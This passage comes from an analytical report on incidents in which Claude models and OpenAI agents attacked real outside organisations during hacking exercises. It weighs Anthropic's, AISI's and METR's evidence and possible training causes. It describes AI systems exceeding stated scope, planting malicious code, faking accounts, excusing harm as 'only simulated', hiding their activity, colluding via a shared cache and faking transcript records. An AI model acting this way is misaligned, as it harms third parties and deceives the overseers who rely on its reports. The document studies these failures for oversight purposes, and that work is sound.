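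For Mythos 5, METR could vary the strength of the evidence more gradually. Anthropic tested only suggestive signs, which did not change the model's behaviour, and an explicit statement, which did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that sometimes got around a check on its code instead of fixing the errors the check had found. As the researchers reduced the number of errors, the model cheated less often, which supported their view that it was avoiding work. If Mythos 5 attacked less often as the evidence got stronger, its beliefs would seem to matter after all. If only an explicit statement changed its behaviour, the case for recklessness would be stronger.

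METR could also fix the comparison behind the 79% figure by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the original prompt with each piece of evidence, and by mixing in results from exercises that really had no internet access. If the copies still recognised the real internet after reading that they were offline, the false prompt would be a much weaker excuse. METR could also ask each follow-up question in several wordings, including some that do not suggest an answer.

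To check the activation readings, METR could ask Anthropic to run the same NLAs on sealed exercises and have people grade the descriptions without knowing which run each came from. If "this is real" appeared just as often in the sealed exercises, Anthropic would have little evidence left of unspoken doubt.

Anthropic has reported no replays of the early Opus 4.6 run, which leaves an obvious gap. METR could restart that run from the failed attempt to abort, in one version with a working abort command and in another without one. The first version would show how reliably the model quits when it can. In the second, METR could add a banner refusing access, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.7, to test whether a model that never questioned its permission would respect a refusal.

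## Whether the behaviour is general and where it came from

Seven runs are too few to show how Claude models usually behave, so Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and tested eight of its models in them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran similar simulations after Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer during one of AISI's own tests. Both found that Mythos 5 was unusually willing to attack outsiders and that other models did so less often. Nobody has yet traced this behaviour to a cause.

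### The incidents rebuilt as simulations

In these simulations, an AI model called the auditor generates the tested model's whole environment, including websites, command outputs and messages from people. Each run starts afresh, without the earlier misbehaviour that is present when Anthropic restarts a recorded transcript.

The closest replica of the incidents is a capture-the-flag exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a backdoored package, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

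The instructions in this exercise stated a scope, unlike those in the real incidents. The result therefore counts against Anthropic's July claim that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated one. Mythos 5, at least, often ignores a stated scope when it has no other way to finish the task.

Another set of non-hacking tasks covered software engineering, data engineering and machine learning, and DevOps (deploying software and running servers). The model could not finish any of them without probing or breaking the simulated boundary of its sandbox.

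| Model | Severe harm in the impossible hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox tasks are consistent with Anthropic's view that such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, because testing a boundary is very different from stealing a company's data. But they show that models are willing to push past limits outside hacking exercises too. They also show the clearest improvement, since the newest models tried this far less often than the older ones.

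The hacking results show no such trend. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm less often than Mythos 5, but somewhat more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Weaker models may fail before they can fake an identity. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models, because it depends on how the auditor works. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer in both tests, although by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the sandbox boundary more often.

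The absolute rates are probably too high. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often real users give Claude an impossible task with unclear limits.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face, with easy exploits so that it would test willingness rather than skill. To reach the flag, a model had to take over a simulated package manager, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face and use the access token that the upload leaked. None of the eight models did so, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward-hack (score well in ways the designers did not intend) attacked in 38% of runs.

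Mythos 5 never attacked in the Hugging Face runs, which is odd because it did severe harm in 82% of the other runs. This may be because the prompt specified that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count, so the model had little to gain from the attack.

Newer models also did better, though less uniformly, when Anthropic gave them the original transcripts up to the point of an attack and let them take the next turn. Mythos 5.1 held back about 85% of the time in the Mythos 5 incident, 75% in the research model incident and 82% in the Opus 4.7 incident. Opus 5 always held back in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident and almost never in the research model incident. Doing well in a replay of one incident therefore doesn't mean a model will do well in another.

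These replays can't be compared directly with the table, because each newer model took only one turn and was continuing another model's work. Anthropic cautions that the replays may not reliably show what Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would do from a fresh start. But their results are broadly consistent with the simulations, in which both models also took less destructive actions than Mythos 5.

### When the model is right that nothing is real

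In every run of the hacking replica that ended in severe harm, the model had concluded that at least part of its environment was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated all of it as simulated. In the other 24%, it believed the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never caused severe harm after writing that both the systems and the people were real.

The 82% is hard to interpret because Mythos 5 was right that it was in a simulation. A model that would never hurt a real person might still do as it liked when it correctly believed that no real people were involved.

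The rate of harm depends on how often a model decides that its surroundings are fake and how often it then does harm. A replica is a poor measure of the first, because a world written by an AI has giveaways, such as the messages Anthropic mentions from supposed humans that read like AI text. A model should judge the real internet to be fake less often, though the real incidents show that this does happen. If Mythos 5 did so half as often as it did in the replica, and otherwise behaved the same, its rate of harm would fall from 82% to 41%, which would still be alarming.

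Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and they were less likely to do severe harm when they did reach that conclusion. The second improvement is more reassuring because it depends less on how convincing the simulated environment is.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026), recommends treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says the test is simulated. They note that models have said this when it was false, and that OpenAI found talk of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from models doing real work.

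A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse than it would in reality, so a test can overstate the danger from it. A test can also understate the danger from another model, which may behave better because it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

### The UK institute's incident

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, while Anthropic was searching its own records. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

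In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted routes and failed. It then concluded that its target was getting software from GitHub, looked for a project to tamper with, and chose one run by a developer unconnected to the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When a reviewer pointed out problems, Mythos 5 called them an honest mistake, pretended to fix them and tried to add the malicious code again. The project never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

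*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. XenoSpectrum reports that the company considered it about as serious as the PyPI incident.

In some ways the AISI case looks worse. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 had a partial excuse because it was falsely told there was no internet access, but that does not seem to have been a factor here. AISI had deliberately switched on the internet and used the system prompt to tell the model to install any extra software it needed. Mythos 5 also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Anthropic's statement that Claude never tried to conceal evidence covers only the company's own four incidents.

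One agent in AISI's test also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. METR's questions about deception and collusion would need longer answers for this test than they seem to need for Anthropic's incidents.

Like Anthropic and Irregular, AISI made mistakes in its set-up. Some prompts prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the 10 runs where it received such a prompt, according to XenoSpectrum. But AISI says the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

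Järviniemi and colleagues then tested how much clarification it would take to stop Mythos 5. They started at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code, using the summary that replaces the earlier part of a long session. They added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the authorised targets and that the internet was live. They then ran the next 50 turns in a simulator with no internet access.

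With all 16 clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared to continue it in all 25 runs. Once there were about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still went ahead in three of 25 runs.

This result is worse than Anthropic's, in which one line stating that a host was live on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. The timing may explain the difference. Anthropic added its line before the model had done anything harmful, whereas in AISI's version the model had already created an account and posted a booby-trapped bug report, which may have made it more likely to continue.

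AISI also studied the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 kinds that it considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of the model's answers, was that the project contained a file named CLAUDE.md. Developers write such files to guide Claude when it helps them with code, but Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI agent.

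Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues also stress that every invalid justification favoured carrying on. This is weaker evidence, because the maintainer was real and there were good reasons for saying so. The comparison between models is more persuasive because all the models judged the same case.

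To see how widespread the behaviour is, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
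| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The problem therefore extends beyond Claude and Irregular's exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attacked more often than its predecessors. Its 32% attack rate warrants caution because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because that model usually reached its text limit before its runs were due to end.

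A low attack rate also doesn't show why a model held back. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it did not attack. These last three models might attack more often if attacking were easier.

AISI's results are the closest thing so far to outside confirmation that Mythos 5 reasons in a biased way. Its researchers read the unredacted transcripts and ran their own experiments, but AISI is not a detached observer, because its own test made the incident possible and it exchanged findings with Anthropic throughout. The researchers say AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which appears to be separate from METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents.

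### Why newer models behave better

Anthropic and AISI agree that the Claude models released after Mythos 5 attack much less often, but they differ on how far training explains the decrease. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the decrease to better alignment, because the newer models are also much more likely to notice that they are in an alignment test.

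Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of AISI's runs. The later Anthropic models raised it much more often, and AISI's reading of Opus 5.5's transcripts suggests that this suspicion generally leads the model not to attack.

By a rough calculation, suspicion of being tested could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in more than 99% of its runs. The calculation assumes that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, in 60% of runs. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one run out of 300.

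That is a demanding requirement, so better training probably explains some of the difference. But models don't always write down their suspicions, and unwritten suspicion in the newer models could explain much of it. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test while working, but when AISI asked about the purpose of the exercise, it identified one in 45% of its answers.

The two explanations may also be hard to separate. Some of Anthropic's alignment training uses deliberately impossible tasks and rewards the model only for accepting failure. Many of the tests also use impossible tasks. A model trained this way might learn to respect limits, or it might learn to treat an impossible task as a sign that someone is testing whether it respects them. Either lesson would produce equally good scores, but only the first would do much to make the model respect limits on the real internet.

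Researchers could make the tests harder to recognise, or intervene inside the model to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, and see whether the attacks return. Until someone does so convincingly, AISI's caution seems right. The newer models' low attack rates are encouraging about their behaviour in tests, but they are weaker evidence of how the models would behave in an incident like the original ones.

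### What Anthropic found in the training

Anthropic had not been tracking the biased reasoning closely before the incidents. To look for its origin, it wrote 12 scenarios that tended to bring the behaviour out, ran each five times per model, and had an AI grader score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Claude models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged about 4.5 to 5.9, Mythos 5 about 4, Opus 5 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 1.6.

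Anthropic takes this as a sign that the problem is shrinking. The scores also show that biased reasoning is only part of what went wrong with Mythos 5. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were at least as biased in their reasoning by this measure, but they did severe harm about a quarter as often in the hacking replica. Mythos 5 must differ from them in some other way. Perhaps it is more reckless or better able to carry out an attack.

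Anthropic also searched reinforcement learning records for milder cases, in which a model recognised a constraint, justified breaking it and then broke it. In the most common kind, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. In a much rarer kind, which more closely resembles the incidents, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by reasoning that the environment was simulated. This happened in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes.

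Most of these episodes came from a group of tasks in which the model operated mock websites. Some tasks were faulty and could not be solved, so the model made up data, guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it was in a sandbox "anyway".

In training, the model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to think they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. This is a plausible source of the behaviour in the incidents, which also involved a blocked task and doubts about what was real, but the figures do not match well enough to confirm it.

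| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning, early and late | "It's only simulated" as an excuse, late in training, in the related website tasks | Average score for biased reasoning after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1%, 2.1% | 0.081% | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4%, 2.0% | 0.14% | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7%, 2.7% | 0.21% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5%, 2.5% | 0.022% | 1.6 |

Late in training, Opus 5 used the simulation excuse more often than Mythos 5 did, yet it behaves better after training. Early in Mythos 5's training, the excuse appeared in 0.65% of episodes in those tasks. Anthropic gives no early figures for the other models, so it is unclear whether this rate is unusual.

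None of the rates of mild biased reasoning rose during training, so Anthropic concludes that its training does not directly encourage the habit. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because an overall rate can stay flat while some tasks reward a behaviour and others discourage it. The count also includes only cases where the model wrote that it had noticed a constraint, so a model that learned to stop mentioning constraints would seem to improve. Biased reasoning matters outside training too, since it can mislead the automated monitors that check a model's work.

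Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is the main driver of the boundary-crossing in the sandbox tasks. The altered Opus 4.8 that attacked the simulated Hugging Face shows that training a model to reward-hack can make it more likely to attack, but not that this happened to Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who are outside researchers, similarly suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and call for more work by researchers who have detailed information about the training.

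### The decision to drop alignment tasks from Mythos 5

Anthropic's most useful evidence comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that it trained before release. One was trained with a few early alignment tasks of the kind that reward a model for stopping, and the other without them. Anthropic doubted the quality of these tasks and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that removing the tasks was a mistake. It no longer thinks the tasks were particularly to blame for the laziness, and says dropping them probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned compared with Anthropic's later models.

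To test the effect of such tasks, Anthropic compared two branches of training that started from the same copy of the model, saved midway through reinforcement learning. That copy averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning. The branch that became Mythos 5 ended at about 4.1, and the branch with more alignment tasks ended at about 2.8.

This is better evidence than a comparison between different models, because the shared starting point rules out differences in size or earlier training as explanations. It supports the claim that alignment tasks reduce biased reasoning, at least in Anthropic's simulated scenarios.

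It does not show where the bias came from. The shared copy scored worse than either finished branch, so the bias was already present midway through reinforcement learning, and later training reduced it in both branches. The missing alignment tasks may explain why Mythos 5 kept more of its bias, but they can't explain how it got the bias. A decision about Mythos 5 also can't explain what Opus 4.7 or the early Opus 4.6 did.

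The two original versions also differed in that only the one Anthropic released was trained with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. That penalty might teach a model to continue when it should stop and ask, which is roughly what went wrong in the incidents. Anthropic does not make clear whether the better-scoring branch in its later comparison is the version it rejected or a new one with a wider set of tasks. If it is the rejected version, some of the improvement could come from training without the penalty.

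The comparison has other gaps. Anthropic seems to have trained each branch only once, so the difference between them could partly be chance. It reported scores for reasoning but not how often each branch did severe harm. It also did not report how often each branch suspected a test, so AISI's doubt about the newer models applies here too.

### What training data and staff interviews could settle

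Someone with access to the saved models could run the rejected version of Mythos 5 through the hacking replica and AISI's 100 challenges. If it attacked nearly as often as the released version, the missing alignment tasks would matter much less than Anthropic now believes. They could also train another branch with both the alignment tasks and the penalty for questions, to separate the effects of the two changes. Testing copies saved before the midpoint would show whether the bias built up during reinforcement learning or was there from the start.

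The training records could show how the model was scored when it excused reckless behaviour as simulated. Anthropic has published how often this happened but not the scores. If those episodes scored higher than ones in which the model stopped at the same obstacle, the training rewarded the excuse, even if the model made it less often overall.

Interviews could establish how Anthropic weighed the risks when it chose between the two versions. Only its staff can say how strong the evidence of laziness was, who saw the small decline in the alignment results, and whether anyone argued for keeping the tasks. They could also say whether anyone considered how a penalty for asking questions might affect a model that was unsure whether it had permission.

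## What METR has reported

As of 6 December 2026, METR does not appear to have published a report, interim findings or its terms for investigating the Claude incidents. The last confirmed update was on 9 September, when METR and Anthropic announced their agreement. Anthropic's account therefore cannot yet be compared with METR's findings.

METR has published other work on similar incidents and on some of the same models. Its president testified to the US Senate about the attack on Hugging Face, three of its staff reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe, and METR tested what several Claude models can do. This work helps interpret the incidents, but it cannot replace an investigation of them.

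### What the delay does and does not suggest

METR's list of updates does not reliably show whether a report exists. The 23 November copy lists no report on the Claude incidents, but it also omits three things METR published that month: the speed-up assessment, a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, and the study of public models by Kinniment and colleagues. The apparent lack of press coverage is better evidence that there is no report, because journalists wrote about both of Anthropic's disclosures and would probably have noticed a METR report on the incidents.

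The delay is not unusually long, and nothing about METR's findings can be inferred from it. The closest comparison is AISI's study of Mythos 5's attack on a software developer. The attack ended on 28 July, and AISI published its investigation 87 days later, on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published its own assessment. By 6 December, 88 days had passed since METR and Anthropic announced their agreement. AISI was mainly studying one model in a test it had run itself, whereas METR has four models to study in exercises that other organisations built and ran.

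METR also sometimes finishes work long before publishing it. Its summary of tests on Mythos 5.2 gives observations from 23 September but came out on 9 November (METR, 2026). That summary may have had to wait for a product launch. An incident report does not, but Anthropic may want to check it for confidential information before METR publishes it.

METR has not published an interim report, which is a little more surprising. Its July framework favoured narrow early investigations that would give the public basic facts sooner. METR could have confirmed the number of incidents, or listed the access it had received, without explaining why the models attacked. It may have thought partial findings would mislead people, or the agreement may not allow it to publish them.

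METR might also publish a report on AISI's Mythos 5 incident, which would be easy to mistake for this one. On 31 August, after describing both its own incidents and AISI's, Anthropic said it was planning to work with METR on an independent review, which sounded as though METR would cover both. The agreement announced in September covers only Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR separately. A METR report on the AISI incident would be valuable evidence about Mythos 5, but it would not cover any of the seven runs at issue here.

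### Painter's testimony to the Senate

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee on 30 September. Painter's written testimony covers the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, industry-wide patterns in the risks from AI agents, and ways to anticipate future incidents.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports what Painter told the senators in person, all of it about OpenAI. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. The attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that larger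 effort.

These findings do not carry over to Claude. Investigators of the OpenAI incidents had to explain how hundreds of agents came to cooperate and why they covered their tracks, whereas Anthropic says each Claude model worked alone and was still trying to complete its assigned exercise. METR has to explain why single models kept going despite signs that they were attacking strangers. Showing that the two sets of incidents have a common cause would require evidence from both companies.

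Comparing the rates would be particularly misleading, because neither shows how a model would behave in the other company's test. About 7% of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, whereas Anthropic's first search found attacks on real organisations in about 0.004% of runs. OpenAI's agents were in contact with one another, so the 700 that took part did not each decide independently to attack. In most of the Claude runs, the model probably had no reason to leave its exercise.

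Painter's account of the cover-up matters more for the Claude investigation, because nearly everything known about the Claude incidents comes from transcripts. If a model could alter its own transcript, an investigator could read all of it and still be misled. On 6 October, METR published a post arguing that AI systems are starting to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore protect the tools they use to observe models as carefully as other critical security systems.

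There is no sign that the models altered their transcripts in the four incidents, but METR has good reason to check because Mythos 5 tried to hide what it had done in AISI's test. METR could compare the transcripts with records the models could not have changed, such as PyPI's record of the upload. It could also ask Anthropic how its software stores transcripts and whether a model could write to them from inside an exercise.

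Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers do not know how many incidents involving AI agents there have been, because companies may never report many of them. Testimony about one well-documented attack at OpenAI cannot supply that number. The Claude incidents illustrate the problem, since at least two of the break-ins were discovered only because Anthropic searched its own records.

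The hearing also gives some idea of how a METR report might be used. Josh Hawley, who chaired it, asked why AI companies should not pay for the damage their systems do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that criminal laws often require proof of human intent, which is difficult when an autonomous system acts. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

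None of the Claude incidents is known to have caused harm of that kind. Ohm said existing negligence law might also apply to AI companies. A negligence claim over the Claude incidents would probably depend more on what Anthropic and Irregular knew about the network, and what they failed to check, than on whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff could uncover some of those facts, though METR is not investigating liability.

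### The review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October, METR published a review of the section on risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published on 14 August, assesses the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, the report is 186 pages long and raised its rating of the misalignment risk in those settings from "very low" to "low".

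The rating is about catastrophic harm, so it could be correct even if Claude models sometimes break into companies. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without being noticed). It then distinguishes misalignment it knows about from severe misalignment it may have missed. The unknown kind could affect a model's behaviour in most situations or only in certain contexts. Finally, it argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

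Anthropic considers the safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. For that case, its argument relies heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment.

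The incidents bear on several of these claims:

| Anthropic's claim | How the incidents bear on it |
|---|---|
| Known misalignment is expected to do little harm | The models harmed real organisations, though on nothing like the scale of a catastrophe |
| Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely | Anthropic had described milder forms of the behaviour in earlier models, but says its pre-release tests gave no warning that it could be this severe. This weakens one of the four supporting arguments. But the behaviour may be largely confined to hacking exercises |
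| Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is expected to do little harm | The models attacked outsiders in an unusual situation that Anthropic had never tested |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Nothing caught the January incident for about seven months, although Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards |

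The third claim is probably the most affected. A model can pass a broad set of tests and still behave badly in a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to test. Anthropic acknowledged in the risk report's list of limitations that such context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. It also warned that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. AISI later raised the same doubt about the newer models' good results.

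An appendix to the risk report describes how Anthropic isolates its tests from other systems and monitors what models do in them. Both the isolation and the monitoring failed in the incidents. Anthropic considers catastrophe less likely to result from customers' use of its models than from its own, so weaknesses in its internal testing matter especially to its argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the risk report. The review seems to have criticised how Anthropic reached its conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post published a week later, has a section on METR questioning the report's methodology. This criticism does not mean METR thinks the risk is higher than "low".

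Even a very critical review of this kind could not replace the investigation. METR could judge from the risk report whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but it could not check that evidence against the transcripts, run the models or ask staff what had happened. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review.

The risk report was already out of date in an important respect when METR published its review. The report covers the period up to 15 July, eight days before Anthropic began searching its records. When Anthropic published the report in August, its only public explanation of the incidents was the one from July, which it withdrew on 9 September.

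Anthropic changed its diagnosis but kept its risk rating. On 22 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and referred readers to the August report. That may be reasonable, since the incidents were far from catastrophic. But the September findings were about models explaining away evidence of harm, which could affect how well Anthropic's tests and monitors work. METR's review relied only on the August report, so it could not assess whether the rating still holds given those findings.

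On 12 March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. The January incident involved an early version of that model, but neither Anthropic nor METR could take it into account because Anthropic did not discover it until August. This shows even more clearly the weakness of relying on a company's own report, because outsiders need the underlying records to find an incident that the company missed.

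### METR's tests of Claude models

METR has also published short evaluations of Claude models around the time of their release. These evaluations were mainly about whether AI could speed up or take over AI research, and none of the reported findings concerns attacks on outsiders.

On 22 September, two weeks after the investigation was announced, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests on Opus 5.5. METR wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access through an API, which lets software send requests to the model. The tests consisted of five tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research competition and a set of conceptual reasoning problems.

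METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final text, which also appeared in the model's system card. In that card, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development. Anthropic added that findings from external testing were consistent with this conclusion. METR had said it was not verifying whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold, so its results may support Anthropic's conclusion, but METR did not certify it.

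The summary has even less information about the incidents. Opus 5.5 was not one of the four models involved, and METR said it had not tried to assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties. AISI did test for such properties and found that Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in its simulations. But in Anthropic's tests without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. These results are compatible, because a model may help a malicious user and still not attack outsiders on its own initiative.

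METR's evaluation of Mythos 5 is more relevant because Mythos 5 was one of the models in the incidents. METR (2026) published it on 9 June, more than six weeks before Anthropic began its search. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. The tasks were not hard enough to establish the limit of its abilities, but METR thought the improvement was roughly what past trends would predict. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

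METR did notice some poor judgement. Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

Mythos 5 also gave too little weight to important evidence in the PyPI run, but the June results may not be an early sign of the same problem. METR did not report that the June mistakes tended to favour carrying on, as mistakes from biased reasoning would. To test for that bias, METR would have to go back to the transcripts and count how often the model's errors made it easier to continue or declare success, and how often they made it harder. If the errors went both ways, they would look more like ordinary limits on the model's ability.

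The June evaluation also shows why METR's investigation has to measure propensity separately from capability. METR found Mythos 5's capabilities roughly on trend, so an evaluator who looked only at capability would have had no reason to single it out. But in later simulations, Anthropic and AISI found it far more willing to attack outsiders than the other Claude models they tested.

The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 has the same limitation. METR relied on API access, a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher and other information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified, but probably could not fully automate AI research. METR directed readers to the speed-up assessment for a broader picture based on much more internal information.

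All of these evaluations took place around a model's release, whereas the four incidents happened during testing. Two of the models involved, the research model and the early version of Opus 4.6, were never on sale. METR argued in a January 2025 post that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them before release is not an adequate way to manage the risks. In the Claude incidents, the testing itself caused the harm, so even a careful evaluation of the finished model would have come too late to prevent it.

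## How independent the investigation is

METR depends on Anthropic for access to the transcripts, the models and the people who arranged the exercises. Without a report on the Claude incidents, the best guide to METR's independence is how it has handled similar work, especially its August report on the OpenAI incident and its November speed-up assessment at Anthropic.

### What happened at OpenAI

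Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. METR's president later told the Senate there were about 10,000 agents. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

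OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same package store. One agent began leaving messages there by creating folders in the store's cache. Others found them, and the cache became the shared message board. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

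The attack on Hugging Face began with the agents' attempts to fool this imaginary scorer. They hoped to find other ExploitGym runs on the platform that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to upload a dataset that made the company's servers release unrelated data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own code on the servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

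Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. They could not rule out subtler ones, because a successful fake might leave no trace.

### The limits on that investigation

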